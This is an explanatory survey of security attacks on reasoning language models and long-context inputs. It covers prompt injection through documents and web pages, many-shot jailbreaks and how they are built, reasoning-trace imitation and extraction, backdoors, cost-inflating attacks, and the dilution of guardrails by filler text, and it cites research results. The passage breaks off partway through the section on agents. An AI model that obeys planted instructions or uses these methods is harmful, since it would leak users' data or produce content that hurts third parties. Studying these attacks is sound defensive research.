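# Attacks through reasoning traces and long inputs in large reasoning models

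## Reasoning models, long inputs and what an attacker wants

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Some products show the user the full trace, while others show a summary or hide it. These models also accept inputs as long as several novels, and companies run them as agents, programs that read documents, search the web, execute code and send messages on someone's behalf. Security researchers have found ways to exploit each of these features. An attacker can bury instructions in a long document or fill a prompt with examples of bad behaviour for the model to copy. An attacker can also imitate the model's reasoning, lengthen it to waste money, tamper with the data used to train it, or recover a trace that the provider meant to keep private.

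### Tokens and the context window

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. A token can be a single character, a piece of a word or a whole word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token for the Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The model produces its output one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written.

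The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, this limit covers the system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see), every earlier message, documents, images, tool results, tool descriptions, and the model's own reasoning and answer.

Earlier models could process 8,000 tokens at a time and later ones 32,000 or 128,000, according to Google's *Long context*. Windows of a million tokens are now common. Anthropic offers them on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and offers 200,000 on some older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists up to a million tokens of input and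 64,000 of output. Google's downloadable Gemma 4 models reach at most 256,000, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page. Google equates a million tokens with eight average English novels or 50,000 lines of code.

Filling a window like this is cheap. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so a full 922,000-token input costs about $18.

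Long inputs also let a model do more in-context learning, which means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Google reports that Gemini, given a prompt with a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 paired sentences, learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, about as well as a human learner with the same materials. Models can learn from harmful examples in the same way. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with many examples of an assistant misbehaving, and relies on the model to continue the pattern.

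### One stream of text, divided by role tags

All of this reaches the model as a single run of tokens. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) stress how little separates the company's instructions, the user's question, a retrieved web page and the model's own reasoning. They sit end to end, divided by role tags, which mark text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, for instance, each message opens with a marker followed by the name of the role, and the chain of thought goes into a separate channel from the reply.

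OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which nobody can override, rank highest. Next come system messages from OpenAI, messages from the developer who built the application, messages from the user, and default guidelines that context can displace. Tool results and quoted text have no authority. If a web page contains a sentence ordering the model to forward the user's files, the model should treat that sentence as information about the page, not as an instruction.

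(This is trained behaviour. No lock in the software stops a model from obeying the web page, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully live up to the document.)

OpenAI formally ranks assistant messages at the bottom, alongside tool results, and tells the model not to let its earlier messages change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. But a model is meant to act on its reasoning trace, and Ye and colleagues interpret the reasoning tag as an instruction to trust the text and follow its conclusions. An outsider whose text passed for reasoning would therefore gain influence without needing a higher rank. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds, regardless of its tag.

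### How the trace shapes the answer

Early work on chains of thought asked a language model, in the prompt, to spell out its steps. The survey *Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats OpenAI's o1 series as the start of reasoning models as a distinct class. When o1 appeared in September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that its most interesting feature was the "reasoning tokens", which customers paid for but could not see. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and an automatic check rewards the attempts that end in the right answer, which leaves the model free to vary the steps in between.

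Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace divides 1071 by 462 and gets a remainder of 147, divides 462 by 147 and gets a remainder of 21, finds that 21 goes into 147 exactly, and stops. The model then writes its reply as a continuation of text that already contains the answer. If someone changed the first remainder to 148, a model that carried on without checking would get remainders of 18 and 4 before reaching a final answer of 2, and every step after the false one would be correct arithmetic. Models do sometimes check, and Anthropic describes Claude testing intermediate results and dropping approaches that fail. But the reply still depends on the trace, so anyone who can influence the trace can influence the reply.

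Some providers hide the reasoning trace from users. OpenAI says it does this because a trace may contain material that breaks its policies, since the model may reason about answers it shouldn't give, and because it has competitors. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, the thinking of reasoning models was often less safe than their final output, which gives some support to the concern about content. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a separate model, and mentions preventing misuse as a reason. Several of its models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the reply. A hidden trace still takes up room in the context window, and the customer still pays for it as output. Anyone who runs a downloadable model can read its full trace.

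### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise a 300-page supplier contract and check the renewal price against the supplier's website.

1. The application assembles the request: the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the employee's question, the contract. Outside text enters here twice. The employee has typed about 40 words, or some 60 tokens. The contract, which the supplier's lawyers wrote, comes to about 120,000 tokens if one goes by Anthropic's estimate that 200,000 tokens hold 500 pages.
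2. The model writes a trace. It restates the task, finds the renewal clause and decides to look up the price. Nobody outside adds anything at this point. But the trace may quote or paraphrase the contract, and then the supplier's words appear a second time under the model's own tag.
3. The model asks for a web page and pauses. The application fetches the page and appends it as a tool result. Outside text enters again, from anyone who can edit that page or post a comment on it.
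4. The model reasons some more with all of this in view. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, like Anthropic's guide, describes models that think between tool calls, so steps 3 and 4 may repeat many times before the task is done.
5. The model writes its summary. If the employee asks a follow-up question, the application sends the history back, and recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning in it by default. Whoever controls the application could try to alter the history on the way, which is one reason Anthropic has the trace travel as an encrypted copy.

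When a user asks a single question of a chat model with no tools, all the outside text comes from one person through one channel under one tag, so a defender knows where to look. The model produces no reasoning trace that an attacker could imitate or prolong. The worst result is a bad piece of text, which a person would still have to act on. In the contract example, by contrast, the employee wrote about one in every two thousand input tokens, even before the web page was added, and the assistant can act without anyone reading its reasoning first. If it can also send email, a sentence on page 212 could in principle cause it to send one.

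### Who attacks, and what for

Four kinds of attacker recur in the research, and they differ mostly in which part of the stream they can write.

When the attacker is the user, they write the user messages and usually want a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce output its safety training was meant to prevent. This attacker sees every reply and can rephrase and try again.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions where a model will later read them, such as in a web page, email, shared file or code repository, and the model obeys them. The attacker often can't see the conversation or know exactly what the user will ask, and gets perhaps one chance per reader. The attacker's advantage is that the victim is someone else, who has done nothing wrong and may never notice the attack.

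An attacker who supplies training data acts months earlier, by slipping bad examples into the data a developer uses to train a model. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. Ordinary testing will miss the backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.

An ordinary API customer (an API is the interface through which programs call a model) pays for access and writes the application. OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, and notes that the model cannot tell whether there is a separate end user. A customer can also send thousands of requests and keep the outputs, which is useful to an attacker who wants to steal the reasoning itself.

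Wang and colleagues sort attacks on reasoning models into four types: attacks on reasoning length, attacks on answer correctness, prompt injections and jailbreaks. This scheme mixes goals with methods, since an attacker who injects a prompt always has some further goal. Sorting by goal alone gives five categories. One is harmful output, meaning text the model should have refused to write, such as instructions for making a weapon. Another is a hijacked action, a tool call that serves the attacker, such as making a payment or deleting a file. A third is leaked data, which includes passwords, private documents, the system prompt and the hidden reasoning trace, which a rival could use to train its own model.

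The last two goals, wasted computation and wrong answers, get less attention outside the field. Reasoning costs money by the token. One GPT-6 Astra reply that runs to the 128,000-token limit costs $6.40 at the standard rate, and an attacker who can provoke such replies at will can run up a bill or slow the service for everyone else. Some models waste tokens even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark by Hashemi and colleagues on which reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as the questions needed. A wrong answer may not look harmful to any filter. In the contract example, it might be a renewal price that is wrong by one digit, below a page of plausible working.

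### How researchers measure success

Attacks are usually scored by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a stated judge decides that the attacker reached the goal. Almost any disagreement about the rate will be over who judges success or which attempts are counted.

When an attacker wants a model to take an action, success can be easy to judge. Ye and colleagues gave an agent command-line access, a local file of secrets and a web page to summarise, and hid an instruction in the page. They counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Harmful text is much harder to judge. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for phrases of refusal, or another language model with a marking scheme. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests, but only 25 of the answers contain anything a criminal could use, the reported success rate is 60%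 if the judge counts every non-refusal and 25% if the judge requires usable detail. With reasoning models, evaluators must also decide whether to mark the trace along with the reply. Given what Zhou and colleagues saw, marking both will tend to raise the reported success rate.

The test set matters at least as much. A common one for jailbreaks is StrongREJECT, a list of 313 harmful requests. Ye and colleagues report that the bare requests and standard jailbreaks succeed 0 to 4% of the time on six OpenAI models, with the figures for standard jailbreaks taken from OpenAI's model cards. But they also cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark results. Ye and colleagues suspect that models learn to recognise familiar attacks but remain vulnerable to new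 ones. If so, a fixed list mainly measures how familiar the list is to the model. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test.

Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks in the web-page test, so the measured success rates are imprecise. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and 26 successes with anything from about 18 to 35%. An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 2% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts works is about 64%. Two studies of the same model can therefore report very different rates just because one allowed a single try per request and the other allowed fifty.

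## Theoretical reasons why more text can mean more risk

The formula for repeated attempts has a counterpart within a single attempt, with tokens in place of attempts. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, use this counterpart to argue that a long reasoning trace is riskier than a short one if an attacker can read it. Another argument is that long texts are dangerous because they draw a model's attention away from the few words that matter. The argument against both is that a model with more room to reason will apply its rules better.

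### A small risk at every token

Wu and colleagues label some tokens in a model's vocabulary malicious, such as pieces of a secret key or words that break a policy, and ask how likely it is that at least one of them appears in the first *L* tokens of a trace. This probability can't fall as *L* grows, because any trace with a malicious token among its first 100 also has one among its first 200. If every position also carries a risk of at least *p*, whatever came before it, then the probability is at least

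1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

A trace of *L* tokens is clean only if none of them is malicious. Each token is non-malicious with probability at most 1 − *p*, given that the earlier ones are clean, so the chance of at least one malicious token is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 1% at 100 tokens and 80% at 16,000, the smallest and largest thinking budgets (the number of reasoning tokens a model may use) in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

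The claim that the probability can't fall as a trace gets longer is close to a tautology, but it applies only when the longer trace continues the shorter one. If a user asks the model to think harder, the model may write a different trace from the first word on, and then the claim doesn't apply.

The bound requires that the risk at each token never drop below *p*, however well the trace is going, but it doesn't require the tokens to be independent of each other. Some minimum risk exists in principle, since a language model ordinarily gives every token in its vocabulary a positive probability. But if *p* is one in a billion, the bound at 16,000 tokens is only 0.0016%. The risk could also fall as the trace goes on. Suppose it starts at one in ten thousand and halves every thousand tokens, as the model settles into a refusal or a harmless calculation. The total probability then levels off at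 about 13% as the trace gets longer.

People have used the same arithmetic to predict that language models must fail at long outputs. With a 1% error rate per token, a 100-token answer would be right only 37% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models do much better than this, and explains the difference by uneven risk: errors gather at a few key tokens, while grammar and context leave little room for error in the rest. If malicious tokens also gather at a few points, then one should count those points, and they may grow much more slowly than the length. (The comparison only goes so far. A model can correct a wrong sum later in the trace, but it can't take back a password that someone has already read.)

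A malicious token may also be harmless. For example, a model may repeat an injected instruction in its trace and then correctly ignore it. Wu and colleagues accept that the danger depends on what the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker usually cares about the final output, so an instruction repeated in the trace matters little. A secret key, by contrast, is exposed as soon as it appears in a trace the attacker can read. With harmful requests, the trace may contain usable instructions even when the reply is a refusal, though such instructions require many tokens in the right order.

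Hiding the trace removes much of this risk. It doesn't help if an attacker extracts the trace, or if the model calls tools while it reasons, since a tool call takes effect whether or not anyone reads the trace.

### Attention spread thin

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens. For the token it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each token it can look back on, another list called a key. Multiplying the query with a key gives that token a score *z*. The softmax function then turns the *n* scores into weights:

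weight of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each added token reduces the weight on the others. A large model repeats this step across many layers, each with parallel units called heads.

Suppose that a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, and that one head gives them the same score as everything else. Among 1,000 tokens they get 2% of the attention. Among 47,000 they get 0.04%. (47,000 tokens is the length of the longest trace in an experiment by Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, who propose that long harmless reasoning weakens refusal in roughly this way.)

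To keep their 2%, the 20 tokens need higher scores than the rest. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derive how much higher. If *k* of the *n* tokens share one high score and all the others share a lower one, the *k* tokens keep a share *c* of the attention when the difference is at least

ln[ (*n* − *k*)/*k* × *c*/(1 − *c*) ]

For 20 tokens among 47,000 to receive a 2% share, the required advantage is ln 47.9, or about 3.9, which means each of the 20 must weigh about 48 times as much as an ordinary token. Because of the logarithm, the required advantage grows slowly with the length of the text, reaching only 6.9 at a million tokens.

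Scores in an average attention head vary enough to allow an advantage of 3.9. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two small Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, and the widest was 32.7. This gap is only an upper limit on the advantage that 20 particular tokens could have. The last column below shows what those tokens would get if their advantage were 5.8.

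| Tokens in the text | Share of 20 tokens with equal scores | Advantage needed to keep 2% | Share with an advantage of 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 0 | 87% |
| 47,000 | 0.04% | 3.9 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 6.9 | 0.7% |

Veličković and colleagues also prove that if a head's scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* once the text is long enough. To demonstrate this, they trained a single head to pick the largest of up to 16 items. It succeeded 98.6% of the time on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. But this head was trained only on short lists, whereas developers can train their models on long texts.

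Trained models can avoid this dilution of attention in other ways too. They learn to give relevant tokens higher scores, and one attention head that focuses sharply on those tokens may be enough. An early layer can also detect a harmful request and pass that information to later tokens, so that the model no longer depends on finding the original 20. Vasylenko and colleagues study sparse alternatives to softmax that give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With one of these, a score advantage of 0.05 would let the 20 tokens keep all of the attention at any text length.

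More text also makes it likelier that some wrong token outscores the right ones. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem about this: the relevant passage keeps its limited advantage, but as competitors multiply, the best score among them goes up. An attacker who writes the surrounding text could presumably speed this up with decoys. (Neither calculation covers many-shot attacks, where the added text does more than distract.)

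Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested dilution on guardrails, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content. They placed unsafe passages in harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guardrail configurations, average detection fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. When they replaced the Wikipedia text with copies of the unsafe passage, average detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless filler, not from length itself.

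The attention measurements fit the simple calculation less well. In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined, attention to the unsafe passage fell only three- to fivefold while the text grew 128-fold. If all tokens had equal scores, attention to a passage of fixed length would have fallen far more. The guardrails evidently resist much of the dilution but still miss the passage. When the researchers multiplied attention from the most relevant heads to the passage by eight, detection rose by 6.4 percentage points, while the same change to random heads did not help. Reduced attention therefore seems to be a cause of the missed detections, but boosting it in those heads recovered only a small part of the loss.

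Longer inputs can also make models perform worse even when they retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, under this condition, the performance of five models on maths, question answering and coding dropped by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew. This effect can hinder attackers as well as help them, since a model that gets worse at coding may also get worse at writing malware.

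### Why more thinking could make a model safer

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) argues that reasoning helps a model apply a rule to a case unlike those in its training. In one test, the model had to multiply 66 by 53 and ignore everything inside a marked block. The attacker had filled the block with 22 examples in which the answer was always 42. In its trace, the model identified the pattern and generated 42 as a possible answer. It then went back to the instruction to ignore the block and calculated 3,498. A model that had to answer immediately could not have rechecked the instruction first.

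According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs to meet four conditions to respond safely under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell data from instructions and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
2. A specification exists that sets out what content to allow and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows this specification, whether from the prompt or from training.
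4. The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including unfamiliar ones.

Their evidence that extra thinking helps concerns only the fourth. They compare the model to a judge who has more time to consider a case but still needs someone else to write the law. The rules are clear in the multiplication test, but much less clear when a user asks how people plagiarised academic work in the past. An automatic grader marked one answer to that question as a violation, but Zaremba and colleagues saw nothing illegal in it. A model can't settle a case like this by thinking longer if the rules don't settle it.

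Prompt injection threatens the first condition. Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a speaker by style, which suggests that models don't reliably meet this condition. If the office assistant mistakes a sentence in the supplier's contract for an instruction from its employer, careful reasoning may only help it carry out that instruction.

Dilution also limits the benefit of thinking. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse a single attention layer and prove that a new reasoning token can carry information from a buried passage only in proportion to the attention it gives that passage. If that attention is tiny, thousands more tokens won't recover the passage unless one of them first attends to it strongly enough to carry its information forward. They also asked small Qwen3 models to find a bug planted in code. Thinking helped when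 the code was short, but the gain nearly vanished as the code grew.

A model can bring a passage forward in its context by restating it, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* recommends having models recite the relevant evidence before they solve a problem. *RAPO* (2026) similarly describes safety reasoning as a form of in-context learning. On this account, each time the model names a concept in its trace and judges whether it is safe, the judgement serves as an example for the final decision. Reasoning unrelated to safety supplies no such examples. If this is right, safety depends on how much of the trace deals with the rule, and a long trace about a puzzle could leave the model no safer. Zaremba and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker might trick a model into thinking less, or draw it into long, pointless reasoning.

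### Extra computation and prior robustness

Thinking helped Zaremba and colleagues' model much less with images whose pixels an attacker had slightly altered. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation. They suspect that the model misreads such images before it starts to reason, so its reasoning starts from a mistake. In one of their examples, a different model described an altered picture of a coot, a water bird, as a person swimming.

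From this they derive the "robustness from inference compute" hypothesis that extra computation during use helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. Models trained on attacked examples (adversarial training) should therefore gain the most.

McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related image-reading models: LLaVA (no adversarial training), FARE (a little) and Delta2 (a lot). The attacker had full access to each model and altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the researchers told the model to trust an accurate written description over the image, and repeated that description up to five times. With large alterations allowed, the average number of steps the attacker needed rose from 6 to 7 for LLaVA, from 7 to 9 for FARE and from 25 to 63 for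 Delta2. With smaller alterations, the average for FARE also seemed to rise, from 19 to 27 steps, but the standard errors are about 7 steps, so this is weak evidence.

Repeating a sentence in the prompt is only a rough substitute for reasoning. Another test had the same three models classify 200 altered images with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but with 200 images, the three gains are too similar to rank confidently. Better support comes from InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that can read images. Thousands of reasoning tokens made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially trained its image-processing component.

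All of these attacks altered images, and text may behave differently. The nearest equivalent for text would be to train a model on planted instructions until it can recognise them, which would bring it closer to meeting Zaremba and colleagues' first condition. If the hypothesis also holds for text, a larger thinking budget would help that model more than one without such training.

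## Experiments with longer prompts

Many-shot attacks became practical during 2023, when the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to the length of several novels. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested these attacks on the models of that time in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) and found that success rose with the number of examples, following a simple curve. Later experimenters replaced the harmful examples with harmless text, moved the request within the prompt or spread it over a conversation to find out which features of a long prompt weaken refusal.

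### Many-shot jailbreaking

To build the attack, Anil and colleagues took a model that its developers had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and had it write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They shuffled these pairs, laid them out as a past conversation between a user and the target model, put the question they wanted answered at the end and sent everything as one message. Each pair counts as one "shot". (The basic version needs API access, because consumer chat sites don't let a user write the assistant's half of the history.)

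"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested the attack on three kinds of task: requests for help with weapons, disinformation and other misuse; yes/no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy; and innocent questions, where the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with five shots (example exchanges in the prompt) but worked consistently with 256. For the misuse requests, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 shots were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

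The curve is a power law:

−E[log *P*(harmful response | *n* shots)] = *C n*^(−α) + *K*

*P* is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful response after *n* shots, and E averages its logarithm over many questions. The minus sign makes the left side positive, so a lower value is better for the attacker. *C* is the height of the curve above its floor at one shot, α is how fast the curve falls, and *K* is the floor, which remains no matter how many examples are added. Anil and colleagues use log probabilities because these change visibly even when successes are too rare to show up in a sample of replies.

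Suppose *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is zero. (These values are invented, and the logarithms are natural.) Every fourfold increase in examples then halves the left side:

| Shots | −log *P* | Typical *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

When *K* is zero, the points lie on a straight line on log-log axes, so a tester who stopped at four shots could extend the line to forecast the result at 256, even though the model looks nearly safe at four. If *K* were 1, the typical probability would never exceed 37%. *P* is the chance of the bad answer for a yes/no question, but for a long reply it is the chance of one exact wording. That chance is tiny even in a thoroughly jailbroken model, so for long replies the curve shows the trend but not the success rate.

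Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form on ordinary tasks such as trivia and common-sense questions, where more examples in the prompt make a model better at answering. They take this as some evidence that many-shot attacks use the same machinery as in-context learning. The shape alone is weak evidence, since many different processes produce power laws. They also derived power laws from a simplified model of attention heads that copy earlier patterns, though they left testing it on real models to others. If the machinery is shared, then a defence that stopped a model from picking up bad habits in its prompt might also stop it from learning Kalamang from a grammar book. (Ordinary safety training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed.)

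Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger values of α. They learned faster from both harmless and harmful examples in the prompt, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of a harmful answer. This suggested that future models would be easier to attack this way unless developers took steps to prevent it. The attack still worked on some later models. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a many-shot prompt succeeded on 50% of harmful requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% to Llama-3.1-8B, and only 12.5% to Mistral-7B.

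### Harmful examples or sheer length

Every shot adds both harmful content and length, so the power law doesn't show which of the two matters. Anil and colleagues also asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception after giving it examples from other topics. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with matching examples. Both prompts contained many harmful examples, so neither length nor the number of harmful examples was sufficient. The examples had to be varied enough for the model to generalise from them.

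Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) came to nearly the opposite view in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They sent 50 clearly harmful questions to Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, preceded by up to 128,000 tokens of other text. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of length, they filled the whole 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples, using longer examples when there were fewer. Success depended mainly on the number of tokens. They then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, a single repeated example, ordinary prose, or meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama 3.1 models so did the meaningless text. Variety of topic made no consistent difference.

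These comparisons have a serious weakness because Kim and colleagues kept a role-play instruction, itself a jailbreak attempt, in the prompt throughout. With a plain, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt came close to the maximum length. So for most of the range, the experiment measured how filler changes the strength of another attack. Attack success also didn't rise steadily with length. With question-and-answer examples, it typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, about a page of text, then fell and rose again near the limit.

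Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Harmful examples made this version more compliant and harmless ones didn't, as Anil and colleagues would have predicted. After the extra training, the model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, and the model may have learned to recognise harmful examples without becoming more robust to long prompts in general. That would partly explain why the two studies disagree. Kim and colleagues also suggest that the results differ because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues used newly written ones that the models had perhaps not seen before.

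### Harmless text around a harmful request

Shah and colleagues dropped the harmful examples and the role-play. They took 80 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and surrounded each with model-written educational text that covered the same subject but didn't contain the answer. An attempt counted as a success only if a trained classifier judged that the reply fulfilled the request.

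| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% |

The effect is large on Llama, and on Gemini it amounts to about five more requests out of 80. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but it also got worse at carrying out the requests, so its success rate fell slightly.

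Shah and colleagues conclude that length itself is a primary cause, but one of their tests on Llama counts against this. When they padded the prompt with unrelated web-page code, success rose far less than with on-topic text of the same length. They suggest that the model ignores irrelevant filler but spreads its attention over relevant filler. This fits how softmax works, since added tokens take much attention only if they score well. Another possible explanation is that several pages of textbook prose make the request look like schoolwork. The comparison also changes format as well as topic, because the unrelated filler was code and the related filler was prose.

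They tested position separately, by moving the request through 20,000 tokens of text. On Llama, the attack worked best with the request at the very beginning and steadily worse as it moved towards the end. Qwen was also most vulnerable with the request first. When the request stood in the middle, Qwen refused least often and yet produced the least harmful output, apparently because it lost track of what it was supposed to do. (A study that counted only refusals would have called this the most dangerous position.)

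An attacker with a fixed number of tokens can use them to pad a request or to repeat it. Shah and colleagues estimated which works better, leaving out the one-off work of writing the filler. With 50,000 tokens, they found that about five requests with 10,000 tokens of padding each were more likely to succeed at least once than about 500 bare requests.

Chen and colleagues' guardrail experiment still separates length from content most cleanly, because it compares harmless filler with repeated harmful text at equal lengths. When they shortened the input, detection rose from 48% to 70% if the guardrail received only the unsafe passage, but fell to 24% if it received only an equally short piece of filler. They conclude that shortening an input helps only if the unsafe passage is kept. However, they tested classifiers, and a chat model deciding whether to refuse may behave differently.

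### Requests in plain view and requests in pieces

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. They placed 100 harmful requests at random points in text from old books, then asked a neutral question that required the model to use what it found. With no book text, every model responded safely to every request. On average, the models responded safely to 96% of requests at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000. Gemini-3-flash accounted for most of the drop, falling to 55%, while the other 14 models averaged 97%.

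This is close to a null result for length, with two reservations. The requests come from AdvBench, a public list from 2023 that developers have had plenty of time to train against. Fu and colleagues also counted a reply as unsafe only if an automatic judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so partly helpful replies counted as safe.

The same models did much worse when Fu and colleagues split each request into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. The researchers split the requests in three ways, and in the hardest, the model also had to infer a missing link. The table gives the share of safe replies for whole requests and for the hardest split.

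| Model | Whole, no filler | Whole, 64,000 tokens | Split, no filler | Split, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 98% | 93% | 37% |
| Gemini-3-flash | 100% | 55% | 18% | 14% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 100% | 100% | 29% | 64% |
| Average of all 15 | 100% | 95% | 52% | 40% |

The aims stay the same while the splitting and the filler vary independently, so their effects can be measured separately. Without filler, splitting the request lowered safety from 100% to 55%, averaged over the three ways of splitting. Adding 16,000 tokens of book text lowered it to 43%, and increasing the filler to 64,000 tokens lowered it by only one more point. Most of the drop therefore came from splitting. These averages hide large differences between models. Adding filler hardly reduced Claude Sonnet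 4.5's safety when the request was whole but halved it when the request was split, while Qwen3-next became safer with more filler.

On harmless tasks split up in the same ways, gpt-oss-20b worked out the aim 95 to 100% of the time at every length, so difficulty in finding the pieces doesn't explain the failures. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can often piece together a harmful aim without applying the rule they would apply if they read it in one sentence. The position of the fragments made little difference, unlike in Shah and colleagues' test, but here the instruction always came last and only the material it referred to moved.

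### Agents with long histories

An agent's context window fills up as it works. To imitate this, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm. In this benchmark, an agent with simulated tools is told to commit fraud, spread disinformation and the like. The padding consisted of random tokens, fiction, related Wikipedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, and came either before or after the task.

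Adding random tokens after the task affected the four models' refusal rates differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as padding was added. The paper's abstract reports a fall to about 10%, but its results section reports a fall to only half the starting rate. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at moderate lengths and more often as it neared its length limit.

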